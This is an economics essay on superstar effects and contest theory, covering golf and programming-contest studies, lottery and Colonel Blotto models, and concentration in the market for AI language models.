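Professional golf offers larger prizes, and when Tiger Woods played, everyone knew he was the favourite. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), the economist Jennifer Brown compared other golfers' scores in tournaments with and without him. According to Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse*, they needed 0.8 more strokes over four rounds when Woods took part. Professionals take about 280 strokes over four rounds, so their scores were only roughly 0.3% worse, but a single stroke can decide who wins.

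The 0.8 strokes came from the more skilled golfers, according to an abstract of an earlier version quoted in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*. The less skilled played about as well as usual. The effect grew when Woods was on a winning streak and disappeared when he was in a slump, which suggests that golfers were responding to his chances of winning and not just to the crowds he attracted. Brown found no sign that they did worse because they took more risks. She estimated that their weaker play accounted for about $6 million of the $54.5 million Woods won between 1999 and 2006, according to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), a news report on the study.

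Later work makes this result much less secure. Woods tended to play in different tournaments from the average golfer, and some of his were on harder courses. In *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) found that the highest-ranked players scored about 6 strokes worse in tournaments with Woods before adjustment for the course, the weather and other differences. Brown's 0.8 strokes is what remained after similar adjustments, so fairly small changes in method could alter it.

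Connolly and Rendleman showed in 2014 that the result did not hold after some changes to the list of tournaments. It also weakened when they allowed for conditions that affect every golfer in a tournament at once. If wind or a difficult hole position raises a hundred scores on the same day, those scores are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence about Woods. In 2009, Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo used the tour's partly random grouping of players and found no evidence that golfers played worse when grouped with Woods. That is a weaker objection, because Woods's presence in the tournament can discourage a golfer who isn't playing beside him.

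Babington and colleagues repeated the analysis for men's golf and extended it to women's golf with Annika Sörenstam and to alpine skiing with Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. Their estimate for men's golf was close to Brown's, but they could not rule out that Woods had no effect on highly ranked players. They also found no reliable effect of the other three stars on highly ranked competitors. In women's skiing, they found weak evidence that low-ranked competitors did better against a star.

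Weaker contestants may keep trying against a star because second place still pays well. On the men's golf tour, the winner received 18% of the prize money, the runner-up 10.8% and the player in 70th place 0.2%. In a model by Szymanski and Valletti that Babington and colleagues describe, two weaker contestants facing an almost unbeatable star compete for the second prize as if the star were absent, and they try harder when that prize is larger. But World Cup skiing usually paid only the top ten, with about a third of the money going to the winner, and the discouragement effect did not show up clearly there either.

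The sports studies didn't detect an effect, though they don't rule out a small one. They give little support to the idea that many professionals give up when a star enters. Professionals may also have reasons to do well besides prize money, such as sponsorship and their ranking.

### Programming contests

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, had two advantages over the golf studies: a numerical skill rating for every contestant, and a number of rivals per contestant that was close to random. Their data came from TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests, and covered 2,775 programmers in 755 contests between 2005 and 2007. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The company assigned them at random to virtual rooms, usually of 16 to 20 people, and paid cash prizes to the best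 two in each room.

The researchers estimated how scores changed when a room had 19 contestants instead of 17. The least skilled programmers scored about the same, those of middling skill scored lower, and the most skilled scored higher. More than 95% of the observations were at skill levels where extra rivals did not help, so the average response was negative.

A model by Moldovanu and Sela predicts this pattern. A contestant with almost no chance of winning loses little when another rival arrives, and was making little effort anyway. A contestant in the middle is competing with many people of similar ability, and one more makes trying less worthwhile. The best contestant expects to win without making a full effort, and can try harder to stay ahead of a larger field.

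The top programmers seem to have reacted to added competition in the opposite way to Brown's top golfers, possibly because they faced a different kind of rival. An extra programmer chosen at random was unlikely to be better than the favourite in the room, whereas Woods replaced whoever would otherwise have been the favourite. A strong contestant may work harder to defend a lead and less hard when someone else has it.

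Boudreau and colleagues' results also suggest that the weakest contestants may not be the most discouraged, because they have the least effort to withdraw. But the study included only TopCoder's upper division, so even its lowest-rated programmers had done fairly well. It also measured scores, which depend on more than effort, and it tested the effect of adding rivals, not of facing much stronger ones.

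A later study of the same company, *Motives, Gender, and Experience*, directly examined the effect of stronger rivals on 1,677 programmers over 38 rounds of competition. TopCoder divides contestants by rating, so programmers just above the cut-off face much better opponents than those just below it, despite having almost the same skill. Comparing the two groups confirmed that contestants perform worse against opponents of much higher ability. A weak programmer can therefore do better in a lower division, where rivals are closer in skill and the same effort is more likely to change the result.

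## When does a small holder still get its share on average?

A small holder gets its share on average in a lottery contest. A competition for the best result can work the same way, even though nobody draws a winner at random. But a weak contestant gives up when extra effort has almost no chance of winning the prize.

### One try for each unit of resources

Suppose a company offers a prize for the best new design, and each unit of money pays for one try. The small holder makes one try and its only rival makes 99. If every try is an independent draw from the same range of possible designs, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the best, so the small holder wins 1% of the time.

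Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, work this out for any number of firms. Let F(x) be the chance that a single try turns out no better than x. All 99 of the rival's tries turn out no better than x with probability F(x)^99. The small holder's own try is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking from worst to best, so u = F(x) is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Its chance of winning is the average of u^99:

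∫₀¹ u^99 du = 1/100

In general, a firm that makes z_i tries wins with probability z_i / (z_1 + ... + z_n), which is the lottery contest with r = 1. The shape of F doesn't affect this probability. A small holder with 1% of the tries wins 1% of the time, whether nearly all designs are equally good or one in a million is worth more than all the others together.

Baye and Hoppe (2003) showed in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* that under certain conditions a lottery contest, an innovation contest of this kind and a patent race have the same choices and payoffs. In a patent race, spending buys a daily chance of making the discovery, and a firm that pays for 1% of all the chances is first 1% of the time.

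Jia and colleagues set out the conditions. In the innovation contest, the prize is normally the value of the best design, which rises with the total number of tries, though a suitable choice of F can make it fixed. In the patent race, the firms must care little about delay, and doubling a firm's spending must at most double its chance of discovery. This last condition rules out values of r above 1, the range that hurts a small holder, so we cannot use the result to judge whether a real patent race gives small firms their share.

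A fair chance of winning also doesn't guarantee a profit. In *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), firms can make as many tries as they like, one after another, and submit one design each. With two firms, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per try, each firm keeps trying until it finds a design in the top 2%. That takes 50 tries on average, so together the firms spend an average of 100, the entire prize. The firms keep some profit on average if the number of tries is limited.

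Being able to stop after finding a good design is an advantage in itself. Suppose a small holder can afford only one try against a rival that keeps trying until it finds a design in the top 2%. The small holder has a 2% chance of finding a design that good, and then an even chance of beating the rival's, so it wins 1% of the time. Against a rival that always made 50 tries, it would win one time in 51, or about 2%. Both rivals spend the same on average, but the first saves money when it is lucky early and spends more when it is not.

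### How luck determines decisiveness

Many contests don't consist of separate tries. Suppose instead that the quality of contestant i's product is

q_i = a ln(x_i) + luck

where x_i is its resources and ln is the natural logarithm. Returns diminish steeply, because going from 1 unit to 2 improves quality as much as going from 50 to 100. The constant a sets how much each doubling adds.

Suppose that luck follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the lucky side. Its scale, b, sets how much luck varies, and the standard deviation is about 1.28b. The chance that luck is no higher than t is exp(−e^(−t/b)), so the chance that contestant i's quality is no higher than q is

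exp(−e^(−(q − a ln x_i)/b)) = [exp(−e^(−q/b))]^(x_i^(a/b))

The part in square brackets is the same chance for a contestant with one unit of resources. Raising it to the power z gives the distribution of the best of z tries, as in Fullerton and McAfee's model. Having x_i units of resources is therefore like having x_i^(a/b) independent tries, and the chance of winning is

p_i = x_i^(a/b) / (x_1^(a/b) + ... + x_n^(a/b))

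This is the contest success function with r = a/b. Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, derive a more general version. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, derives the same formula by assuming that luck multiplies performance and follows an inverse exponential distribution. This is equivalent to adding Gumbel-distributed luck to the logarithm of performance.

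If a is 10, a rival with 99 units has an expected quality lead of 46 points over a small holder with 1 unit. The small holder wins 9.1% of the time when b is 20 (so r is 0.5), 1% when b is 10, and only 0.01% when b is 5. The lead is the same in all three cases, but luck overcomes it less often as b falls. Diminishing returns to resources therefore don't protect a small holder when luck has little effect on the ranking.

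In the design contest, r stays at 1 no matter how much the designs vary. If all designs are nearly alike, chance differences are smaller, but the best of 99 is also only slightly better than a typical one, so the rival's advantage shrinks in proportion. This no longer holds when money improves quality in some other way. If better equipment improves all the rival's designs, that advantage becomes more decisive when the designs vary less.

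Fu and Lu argue that a Gumbel distribution suits contests in which each contestant shows only its best attempt. For example, an architect enters only their best design in a competition, and only an Olympic weightlifter's best lift counts. For many common kinds of randomness, the Gumbel distribution describes the best of a large number of random results. With three or more contestants, it is the only distribution of luck in their model that produces the ratio formula.

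The assumed distribution of luck matters a great deal at long odds. If luck follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the small holder's chance falls from 1% to about 0.6% when b is 10, and from one in 10,000 to about one in 5 million when b is 5. A small holder facing a large rival wins only through extreme luck, which is rare in most data on contests.

### Fixed costs, head starts and tries that build on each other

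A fixed cost takes a larger part of a small budget. If each contestant must spend 0.9 units on a laboratory before its first try, the small holder has 0.1 units left and its rival has 98.1, so the small holder's chance of winning falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the laboratory costs 1 unit, the small holder cannot compete. Against 99 rivals of its own size, a 0.9-unit cost would leave its chance at 1%, because every contestant would have 0.1 units left.

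Fixed costs also limit how many firms can make a profit. In Fullerton and McAfee's model, m equally efficient firms competing for a prize P each expect to earn P/m² before fixed costs. If the prize is 100 million dollars and the fixed cost is 1 million, ten firms would each win 10 million on average and spend 9 million on tries, leaving 1 million to cover the fixed cost. If an eleventh firm entered, they would all lose money on average. A fixed cost of 1% of the prize therefore keeps out any firm that expects to win only 1% of it.

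Less efficient firms drop out even without a fixed cost. If two firms pay 1 per try, a third that has to pay 2 or more will make no tries. The sponsor may not want to help it. Fullerton and McAfee find that, under a condition on how firms' costs differ, a sponsor spends the least on a given amount of research by admitting only two firms.

A head start has a similar effect. Suppose the rival already owns a design that would beat 99.9% of new ones, and then the small holder makes 1 try and the rival makes 99. There is a 90.5% chance that none of the 100 beats the old design. The small holder wins only if its new design beats both the old one and the rival's 99 new ones, which happens about 0.1% of the time. If firms can choose whether to try, they may decide not to. When each try costs 1% of the prize, nobody tries to beat a design that already beats more than 99% of new ones, because a try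 would win less than 1% of the time.

Large holders have a much bigger advantage when each try improves on the last than when each try starts from scratch. Suppose each try adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to the quality of the holder's previous design. A holder with one try then has to beat the sum of its rival's random amounts instead of the largest of them.

| Rival's tries | Chance of winning with one try, if tries are independent | Chance if each try builds on the last |
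|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 24 |
| 9 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3,628,800 |

*Calculated for steps that are equally likely to be any size between 0 and 1.*

These odds apply when steps are roughly similar in size and contestants keep their designs to themselves. If progress comes mostly from rare, very large steps, the biggest step usually decides the contest, and the odds in the bottom row move back towards one in ten. If each improvement is public and everyone starts from the latest one, the final improvement is equally likely to come from any try, so a small holder's chance of making it is proportional to its resources.

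A large holder can also lose some of its advantage by repeating ideas. If the rival's 99 tries are nine ideas tried 11 times each, the small holder's one new idea wins a tenth of the time.

### Many prizes instead of one

A small holder with a 1% chance at each of many independent prizes wins 1% of them on average, and its actual share gets closer to 1% as the number of prizes rises.

| Number of equal prizes | Chance of winning at least one | Standard deviation of the share won, in percentage points |
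|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.95 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.15 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.99 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.10 |

*Results for a holder with a 1% chance at each prize.*

Even with 500 prizes, the small holder's share can vary widely by chance. The holder will win between 1 and 10 prizes about 98% of the time, a share of 0.2% to 2%.

The numbers in the table apply only if the prizes are similar in value and independent. If one of the 500 is worth as much as the other 499 combined, the small holder will miss it 99% of the time and in those cases get about 0.5% of the total on average. If the same invention wins all 500, they amount to a single contest.

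A rule that nobody can win twice raises a small holder's share. Fu and Lu show that their contest ranks contestants as if the organiser held one lottery for first place, another among the remaining contestants for second, and so on. Suppose the small holder has 1 unit, three rivals have 33 each, and the top three win equal prizes. The small holder's odds improve each time a large rival wins a prize and leaves the draw. It has a 5.3% chance of winning a prize, so it gets 1.8% of the total prize value on average.

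Having many contests helps a small holder much less if only the overall winner gets anything. Suppose two parties compete in 101 districts, each party's chance of winning a district equals its share of the money, and whoever wins the most districts governs alone. A party with 40% of the money wins about 40 districts on average but has only about a 2% chance of winning a majority, which is close to the result of an auction, where the richer party always wins.

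### Colonel Blotto

In the game of Colonel Blotto, two sides divide their budgets among several prizes without seeing each other's bids, and the higher bid wins each prize. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the game to the mathematician Émile Borel, who described it in 1921. The economist Brian Roberson published a solution for three or more equal prizes and unequal budgets in 2006, and corrected two details in *Errata* (Roberson, 2010).

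Let X be the weaker side's budget, Y the stronger side's and n the number of prizes. If n is at least 2Y/X, the weaker side wins an average share of

X / (2Y)

With budgets of 1 and 99, the small holder's average share of the prizes is 0.51%, about half of its 1% share of the resources. It needs at least 198 prizes to get that much. With fewer than 99, the stronger side can outbid the small holder's entire budget on every prize at once. Between 99 and 198 prizes, the small holder's average share is 2/n − 2Y/(n²X), where n is the number of prizes, X is the small holder's budget and Y is the stronger side's.

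| Number of prizes | Small holder's average share |
|---|---|
| 98 or fewer | 0 |
| 100 | 0.02% |
| 120 | 0.29% |
| 150 | 0.45% |
| 198 or more | 0.51% |

*Colonel Blotto with budgets of 1 and 99, calculated from Roberson's formulas.*

With 200 prizes, the stronger side bids a random amount between 0 and 0.99 on each. The small holder picks about two prizes at random and uses up its budget bidding in the same range on those. On average it wins half of the prizes it competes for, or about one of the 200. It can't do better by spreading its money evenly, because a bid of 0.005 on every prize would almost always lose. The stronger side doesn't know which prizes the small holder will bid on, so it can't concentrate its money there.

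The small holder would win nothing from a single all-pay auction in which neither side had another use for its money. Splitting the prize into enough parts gives it about half of its share, although the higher bid is still certain to win each part. A side with a less extreme disadvantage gets a larger fraction of its share. For example, a side with a third of the total resources wins a quarter of the prizes.

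Resources that come in whole units have a similar cut-off. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, notes that a side loses every prize if its rival can put more units on each one than that side has in total. A navy with 20 ships can send four to each of five sea lanes, so a rival with three ships wins none of them.

Two changes to the rules help the weaker side. The first lets each side overspend in one round and save in another, as long as it keeps to its budget on average. Paarporn and Marden's formula then gives the weaker side X/(2Y) for any number of prizes. The second, which Duffy and Matros (2015) study, awards each prize by lottery instead of to the higher bidder. If the prizes are equal, both sides do best to spread their money evenly. The small holder then has a 1% chance at each prize, so it gets its full share on average.

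Links between the prizes can help or hurt a small holder, depending on what it needs to win. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender that must protect every weak point in a computer network and an attacker that needs to break through only one. Suppose the attacker has 1 unit of resources, the defender has 99, and both keep to their budgets on average. With 10 weak points, the attacker succeeds about 5% of the time. With 100, it succeeds slightly more than half the time with 1% of the resources, because the defender has to spread its resources over all of them. If the budgets are swapped, so that the defender is the small holder, it keeps a network with 10 weak points safe only 0.05% of the time.

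### When winners reinvest

The winner of one contest can often use the prize in the next. The simplest case is a series of fair bets over a fixed total. Suppose the small holder has 1 unit, its rival has 99, and they toss a coin for 1 unit at a time until one of them has everything. Fair bets don't change the small holder's average holding, so that average is still 1 unit at the end, when the small holder has either 0 or 100. It therefore ends with everything 1% of the time and nothing 99% of the time. Any other series of fair bets from the same start gives the same odds, as long as it ends with one side owning everything.

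In a growing economy, a new prize need not come out of anyone's existing holdings. Pólya's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a simple model of this. The urn starts with 1 red ball and 99 blue ones. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each added ball is a prize, and a colour's chance of gaining it equals that colour's current share of the balls.

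The share of red balls eventually settles at a random level. That level averages 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points and a median of 0.7%, and there is about a 9% chance that it settles below 0.1%. Early luck has a lasting effect because each win improves the odds of the next. After 500 draws, there is a 17% chance that nobody has drawn the red ball, compared with 0.7% in 500 lotteries without reinvestment.

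When each prize is small relative to existing holdings, even many prizes with reinvestment leave shares almost where they started. If the urn starts with 100 red balls and 9,900 blue ones, the standard deviation of red's final share is only 0.1 percentage points.

Both holders also have to reinvest at the same rate. If the rival adds a ball for every prize it wins, while the small holder adds half a ball and spends the rest, the small holder's share tends to zero. Similarly, in Trammell's argument about capital, wealth ends up with those who save most.

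When r is above 1, reinvestment pushes one holder's share towards 100%. If r = 2, for example, a holder's chance of winning the next ball is proportional to the square of the number it already has. A holder with 1% of the balls then has only a 0.01% chance of winning the first new ball, and it falls further behind as its rival grows.

Even holders that start equal end up with very unequal shares, which can be explained by treating the urn as a race. Each holder gains balls at its own pace, and with k balls it waits a random time, averaging 1/k², for the next one. Whoever finishes waiting first gets the next ball, which gives the same odds as the urn. For a holder that starts with one ball, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so it would gain an unlimited number of balls in a finite time. One holder reaches that point first, while its rival still has a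 limited number, so the rival's share tends to zero. At r = 1 the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum has no limit, so neither holder reaches that point and both keep a share.

When r = 2, even a holder who starts with 40 balls against 60 ends up with nearly everything less than one time in a thousand. When r is below 1, the two shares drift towards 50% each, wherever they started. Over a long series of contests, whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 can therefore matter more than the starting shares, if r stays the same and the winners keep reinvesting. Real contests may not last long enough for that, and new competitors or technologies can change r.

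### Is the average the right measure?

Suppose a holder needs at least 0.5% of the total to survive.

| How the holder gets its share | Average share | Chance of ending with at least 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share | 1% | 100% |
| 500 independent lotteries | 1% | 88% |
| 100 independent lotteries | 1% | 63% |
| Pólya urn starting with 1 ball in 100 | 1% | 61% |
| One lottery, or fair bets until one side has everything | 1% | 1% |

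The average overstates what a gamble is worth to someone who values the first 1% more than the last, as in Forethought's example of the United States and China. Suppose value grows with the square root of the share, so that four times as much is worth twice as much. A 1% chance of everything is then worth the same as a guaranteed 0.01%, which is a hundredth of the 1% average.

Forethought's example assumed that every tenfold increase is worth the same amount. Any gamble that might leave a holder with nothing is then worse than the smallest guaranteed share, so what losers keep matters a great deal. Suppose the winner gets 50.5% of the world and the small holder keeps 0.5% if it loses, so that its average is still 1%. The gamble is then worth as much as a guaranteed 0.52%, barely more than the 0.5% the holder is sure to keep.

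A charity that could use a thousand times its budget as effectively as its current one has good reason to go by the average outcome, and so does an investor with small stakes in hundreds of unrelated contests. But a movement that must control more than half of all resources to achieve its aim should prefer a 1% chance of controlling everything to a guaranteed 1% share, because the guaranteed share would be too small to achieve that aim.

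A holder's average share also doesn't show what happens to the other holders' shares. If a hundred holders with 1% each enter a lottery for everything, each still gets 1% on average, but one of them ends up with no rival able to oppose it. Each holder has a 99% chance of losing to someone else. That may do little harm if the winner has similar aims, but if the winner is an enemy, it could be far worse than simply having no resources.

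## Does the best AI model take the market?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have a cost structure like that of recorded music. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can then sell the model to any number of customers, and each extra answer adds only the cost of computing time. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) lists high fixed costs and economies of scale among the features that could concentrate the market. It cites Korinek and Vipra (2025), among others, on the advantages early leaders may gain from extra data and from customers who find it hard to leave.

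Buyers also pay more for better answers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on an index of test results. A score ten points higher went with a price about 48% higher, so each extra point adds more to the price than the one before. But the scores alone explained about a tenth of the variation in prices.

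All this resembles the conditions in Rosen's model, and the market does show a superstar effect. A few companies take most of the money, though the best model doesn't take all the sales. Individual models lose their lead within months, but it's harder to say whether the companies behind them do too.

### Where the sales figures come from

Developers rarely publish sales figures for individual models, so most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to nearly every developer's models. Its customers are mostly programmers who build AI into their products, and they can switch models by changing a single setting. OpenRouter counts usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

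Demirer and colleagues collected OpenRouter's figures up to December 2025 and added records of how companies used models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which three of them (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis) published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, reaches similar conclusions from the OpenRouter data. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 for 358 model versions, each a particular trained model that stays the same after its release.

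OpenRouter is a small part of the market. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu) estimates that it handles about 2% of the tokens that AI models process worldwide. OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' direct sales, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines and consumer apps (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). OpenRouter averaged about 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-November. Fireworks, a company that runs open models, which anyone can download and use, was processing more than 40 trillion a day by August 2026 (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

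OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since many chose it so they could switch models. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with contracts and tested systems to change models more slowly. They expect users of consumer apps to change at least as fast, because the developer usually moves everyone to its new model on release day.

### The best model sells more, but not everything

Zhang and colleagues estimated how a version's sales depend on its price and on its capability, which they inferred from many different tests. Suppose two versions differ only in those two respects. If s is a version's share of tokens, k its capability and p its price, the estimates imply

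s_1 / s_2 = e^(2.74 (k_1 − k_2)) × (p_2 / p_1)^0.69

This works like a contest success function, with capability and price in place of money spent. A capability lead of one standard deviation across the models on sale multiplies sales by about 15.

The leading models are usually much closer together than that. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, the best open model had a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The average capability of the models in use rises by roughly one unit a year, so a three-month lag is a gap of about a quarter of a unit. At the same price, a model that far behind would sell half as many tokens as the leader.

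| Capability gap | Tokens per 100 sold by the better model, at the same price | Tokens per 100, at a tenth of the price | Revenue per $100, at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76 | 372 | $37 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 247 | $25 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 124 | $12 |
| 1 | 6 | 32 | $3 |

*Sales of the weaker of two otherwise identical models, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' estimates.*

By these figures, a model three months behind can outsell the leader by charging 90% less, but it would then earn only a quarter as much. The effect of price is the less reliable part of the formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated it mainly by comparing cheap versions with expensive ones. If the expensive ones have advantages that tests don't measure, buyers care more about price than the exponent of 0.69 suggests. With an exponent of 1, the model three months behind would earn about half as much as the leader,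 whatever price it charged.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to taking the whole market on OpenRouter, with more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025. It lost about three quarters of that share within a month of Anthropic releasing the next version, though rivals were also releasing comparable models at the time.

Since then buyers have spread out across models, partly because they want different things. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in all twelve of the uses that OpenRouter tracks, such as programming, law and translation. In December 2025 Google's models led in just over half of them. Programmers had preferred Anthropic's models until xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a fast and cheap coding model in August 2025.

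Within a single use, the market looks more like a superstar market. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 when one seller has the whole market and 2,500 when four sellers split it equally. Translation scored almost 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two sellers. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The figure for all uses together was much lower because different models led in different uses.

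Individual companies also tend to settle on one model. On Azure, slightly more than half of the companies used a single model in any given month. Most of the rest gave more than 90% of their usage to one model and seemed to be only trying out others. The sample is weak evidence about competition between developers, since OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time. But it suggests that a seller can get nearly all of one customer's business and none of another's, so small holders face something more like a contest with many prizes than a contest with one.

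Many buyers don't want the best model. In December 2025, the strongest model scored above 0.7 on the index of test results that Demirer and colleagues used, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for help with search-engine rankings and $0.17 for translation. A customer whose cheap model already translates well enough has little reason to pay for a more capable one.

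It is not clear which model is best. In the third week of November 2026, Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). But test-based rankings had Fable 5.2 at or near the top. The two models were only 24 points apart on Arena's scale, which is usually taken to mean that people would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Fable 5.2 about 53% of the time.

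### A few companies take most of the money

In a typical week, the ten best-selling versions took 88% of paid revenue on OpenRouter, according to Zhang and colleagues. The roughly one hundred others in their data shared the remaining 12%. On average, a version in the top ten took almost 9% of revenue, compared with a little over 0.1% for each of the others.

Estimates for the wider market also show a few large sellers, though their figures differ. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, for companies that connect their software directly to a model. In that estimate, Anthropic has 32% of usage, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the four largest companies' share fell from about 95% in early 2023 to 81% in early 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the concentration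 index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, close to the figure for five equal firms.

Few rivals could match the revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI reportedly took in about $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The comparison probably overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not.

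High revenue has not yet brought steady profits. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit the quarter before, and OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Both companies are spending heavily on computing, so the losses don't show that selling AI models is unprofitable in itself.

Newcomers have found it hard to join the companies at the top. The number of developers with a model on OpenRouter almost doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85. Nearly all the newcomers offered open models, and the number of developers selling closed ones stayed at ten from April onwards. The OECD, using different data, counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number with a model at the price-performance frontier, where no cheaper model is as good, rose from two to eight. Almost all the leading models came from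 the United States or China.

### Why cheap models earn so little

In 2025, open models cost almost 90% less than closed models with the same test scores, yet their share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed below half all year. In their introduction, Demirer and colleagues put the open models' share below 30% throughout, but the detailed figures later in the paper show it rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December.

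Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The tests may miss real differences in quality, or buyers may avoid open models because of their reputation, privacy worries or a lack of customer support. There is some evidence that tests overstated the quality of open models. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it relied on questions or answers that developers could not see beforehand. The gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. The revision also changed which skills the index covers, so the hidden material may explain only part of the increase.

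By late 2026, cheap models were processing the most tokens. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and those six processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 31% of the total. A year earlier, only one of the top nine models was Chinese. American companies sent at least 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in every week from early February, according to Quartz (2026), compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

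Yicai Global reports that the Chinese developers have struggled to turn this traffic into income, because customers with valuable tasks still often pay for foreign models. A developer's share of tokens is therefore a poor guide to its share of revenue, and a ranking by tokens can make a small holder look far more successful than it is.

### Models lose their lead within months

Even the most capable AI models lose market share as better ones arrive. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 versions that were among the most capable at release. The median version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4% of its original share a year later. Rivals' newer versions took about four fifths of the lost share, while the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method.

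Price cuts on existing models played almost no part. Developers rarely change a model's price after release, so a model usually loses customers to a better model at a similar price.

The demand formula also predicts how fast this happens. If a version has a share s of the tokens, its rivals improve by g units of capability a year and θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, the version's share shrinks at a rate of about

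θ (1 − s) g

For programming, θ is about 3 and g about 1, which predicts that a version with a small share will lose roughly 6% of it a week. The measured loss was about 8%. Share fell more slowly in role-play, where it halved in seven months, and did not fall in translation. Buyers who respond most strongly to quality, as in programming, give the best model its largest advantage but are also the quickest to leave it.

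Dollar revenue fell much less than revenue share. Among the versions still on sale after a year, the median one earned only 8% less than it had just after launch, because spending on OpenRouter had grown twelvefold. The 8% figure leaves out versions that developers had already withdrawn. Few markets grow that fast for long.

The lead in the test rankings changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index with 58 points, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's model took first place a day later, while only selected users had access to it. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places by 18 November. Fable 5.2 also led on 3 December, on a companion index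 that tracks progress over time.

Three models led within six weeks, but two of them came from the same company. A developer can keep its customers after its best-selling model is overtaken if its next model is good enough. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single version loses 96% of its value a year, while the capability a developer carries over into new versions loses 39% to 50%, which is still fast enough that the developer has to keep improving its models.

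Companies have still overtaken one another. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. On 30 November 2026, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) reports that Google had 51.5% of the two companies' combined total, after gaining more than ten percentage points in a week. OpenAI's total revenue was more than twice Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2025 but lower than Anthropic's a year later.

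These changes were all among a handful of companies that were already large or well funded. They are good evidence that no company has kept the lead permanently so far, but weaker evidence that an outsider could take it. A lead might become harder to overturn if AI systems start to speed up their own development, or if companies keep their best models for themselves.

### Superstar pay inside the companies

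The superstar effect may also apply to the people who build the models. *A.I. Researchers Are Negotiating $250 Million Pay Packages* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that Meta offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, roughly double its first offer.

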